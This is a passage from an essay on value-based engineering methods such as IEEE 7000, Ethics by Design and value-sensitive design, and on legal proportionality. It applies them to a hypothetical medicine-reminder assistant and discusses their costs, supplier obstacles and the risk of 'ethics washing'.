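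These criteria can exclude bad options, such as selling the users' health data. They are less useful when the daughter wants a message about every missed dose and the mother doesn't want her to get one. Safety and independence are both good for society, and favouring either one would not treat the mother merely as a means. The group then has to rely on its own judgment, much like a provider deciding whether a risk is acceptable under Article 9. Giving priority to the user's own control, as Van Kleek and colleagues propose, would settle the matter in the mother's favour, but IEEE 7000 doesn't include that priority.

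Moraes thinks law does this better than ethics. Courts can end a dispute with a binding decision, and proportionality gives them a method for weighing interests. Moraes therefore wants legal protection to be central and ethical methods to complement it. This follows the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who proposes "legal protection by design", in which engineers build systems that let people use their legal rights. One of Moraes's examples is the cookie banner, where website visitors can refuse to let a company process their data. The example is slightly unfortunate, as Moraes partly recognises, because many companies design these banners to trick people into agreeing.

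Proportionality would help with the daughter's messages. Protecting her mother's health is a legitimate aim, but sending messages only after two missed doses, or only about medicines that are dangerous to miss, would interfere less with her mother's privacy. Proportionality would not help much with the 20-minute wait, because there is no obvious legal right to practise remembering one's tablets. Legal balancing works best for values that the law already recognises, and the law does not cover much of what these methods add.

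### What does it cost?

Value-based engineering requires managers to give the team time for ethical work and to involve a wide group of people. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company applying the method to an existing product must be prepared to invest heavily, because the product often needs a different technical architecture. They also admit that not every investor will want to pay for the good of other people.

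Suppliers may be an even bigger obstacle. IEEE 7000 requires partners willing to give access to their systems, since a supplier could otherwise undermine the team's chosen values. A small company making a medicine assistant would probably buy its speech recognition and language model from a much larger firm, which has little reason to open its systems to a minor customer. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that an organisation may sometimes have to build a component itself. Most small companies can't realistically build a language model, although one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can at least inspect and test it freely.

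Proponents mainly reply that the method is worth the work. They report that it leads to more product ideas and uncovers many more possible harms than ordinary development, and they expect it to make investments last longer. Finding harms early could save money, because changing a reminder is cheaper before the company has sold thousands of devices. But the proponents give no figures for costs or savings.

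Ethics by Design should take less work, since teams can fit its tasks into their normal work and document them with tools they already have. Value-sensitive design is the easiest to adopt in part. Its motto is "progress, not perfection", and a team that can do only ten interviews may still hear about the card game.

### Can a company use these methods as cover?

A company can also adopt a method to make a decision it has already taken look ethical. Moraes warns of this "ethics washing", in which a company invokes values but faces no consequences for ignoring them. The risk seems greatest when the method is introduced late. In a telemedicine case study, Spiekermann and Winkler found that once the business purpose of a system was fixed, managers were less willing to change it in response to the ethical analysis. The makers of the medicine assistant, for example, could hold good workshops about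 the chime, the wait and the evening calls after signing a contract to give the insurer a daily record of every user's tablets.

Proponents can point to safeguards in each method. Ethics by Design begins by comparing the system's purpose with its values, so a team can stop before writing any code. A values hierarchy lets people trace which right a design fails to support. A Value Register shows which requirements the company put off and why. However, the company normally keeps these records itself, and under IEEE 7000 the innovation team can set the thresholds that it later tests its own system against. A team that expected its system to fail could allow the share of doses users remember to fall by 30 percentage points instead of five.

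An outsider could more simply ask for the product plans from before and after the workshops, and a list of what the team dropped, delayed or redesigned. The makers of the medicine assistant could show that they had dropped instant messages to relatives and added a 20-minute wait. If the two plans were the same, the workshops probably changed nothing.
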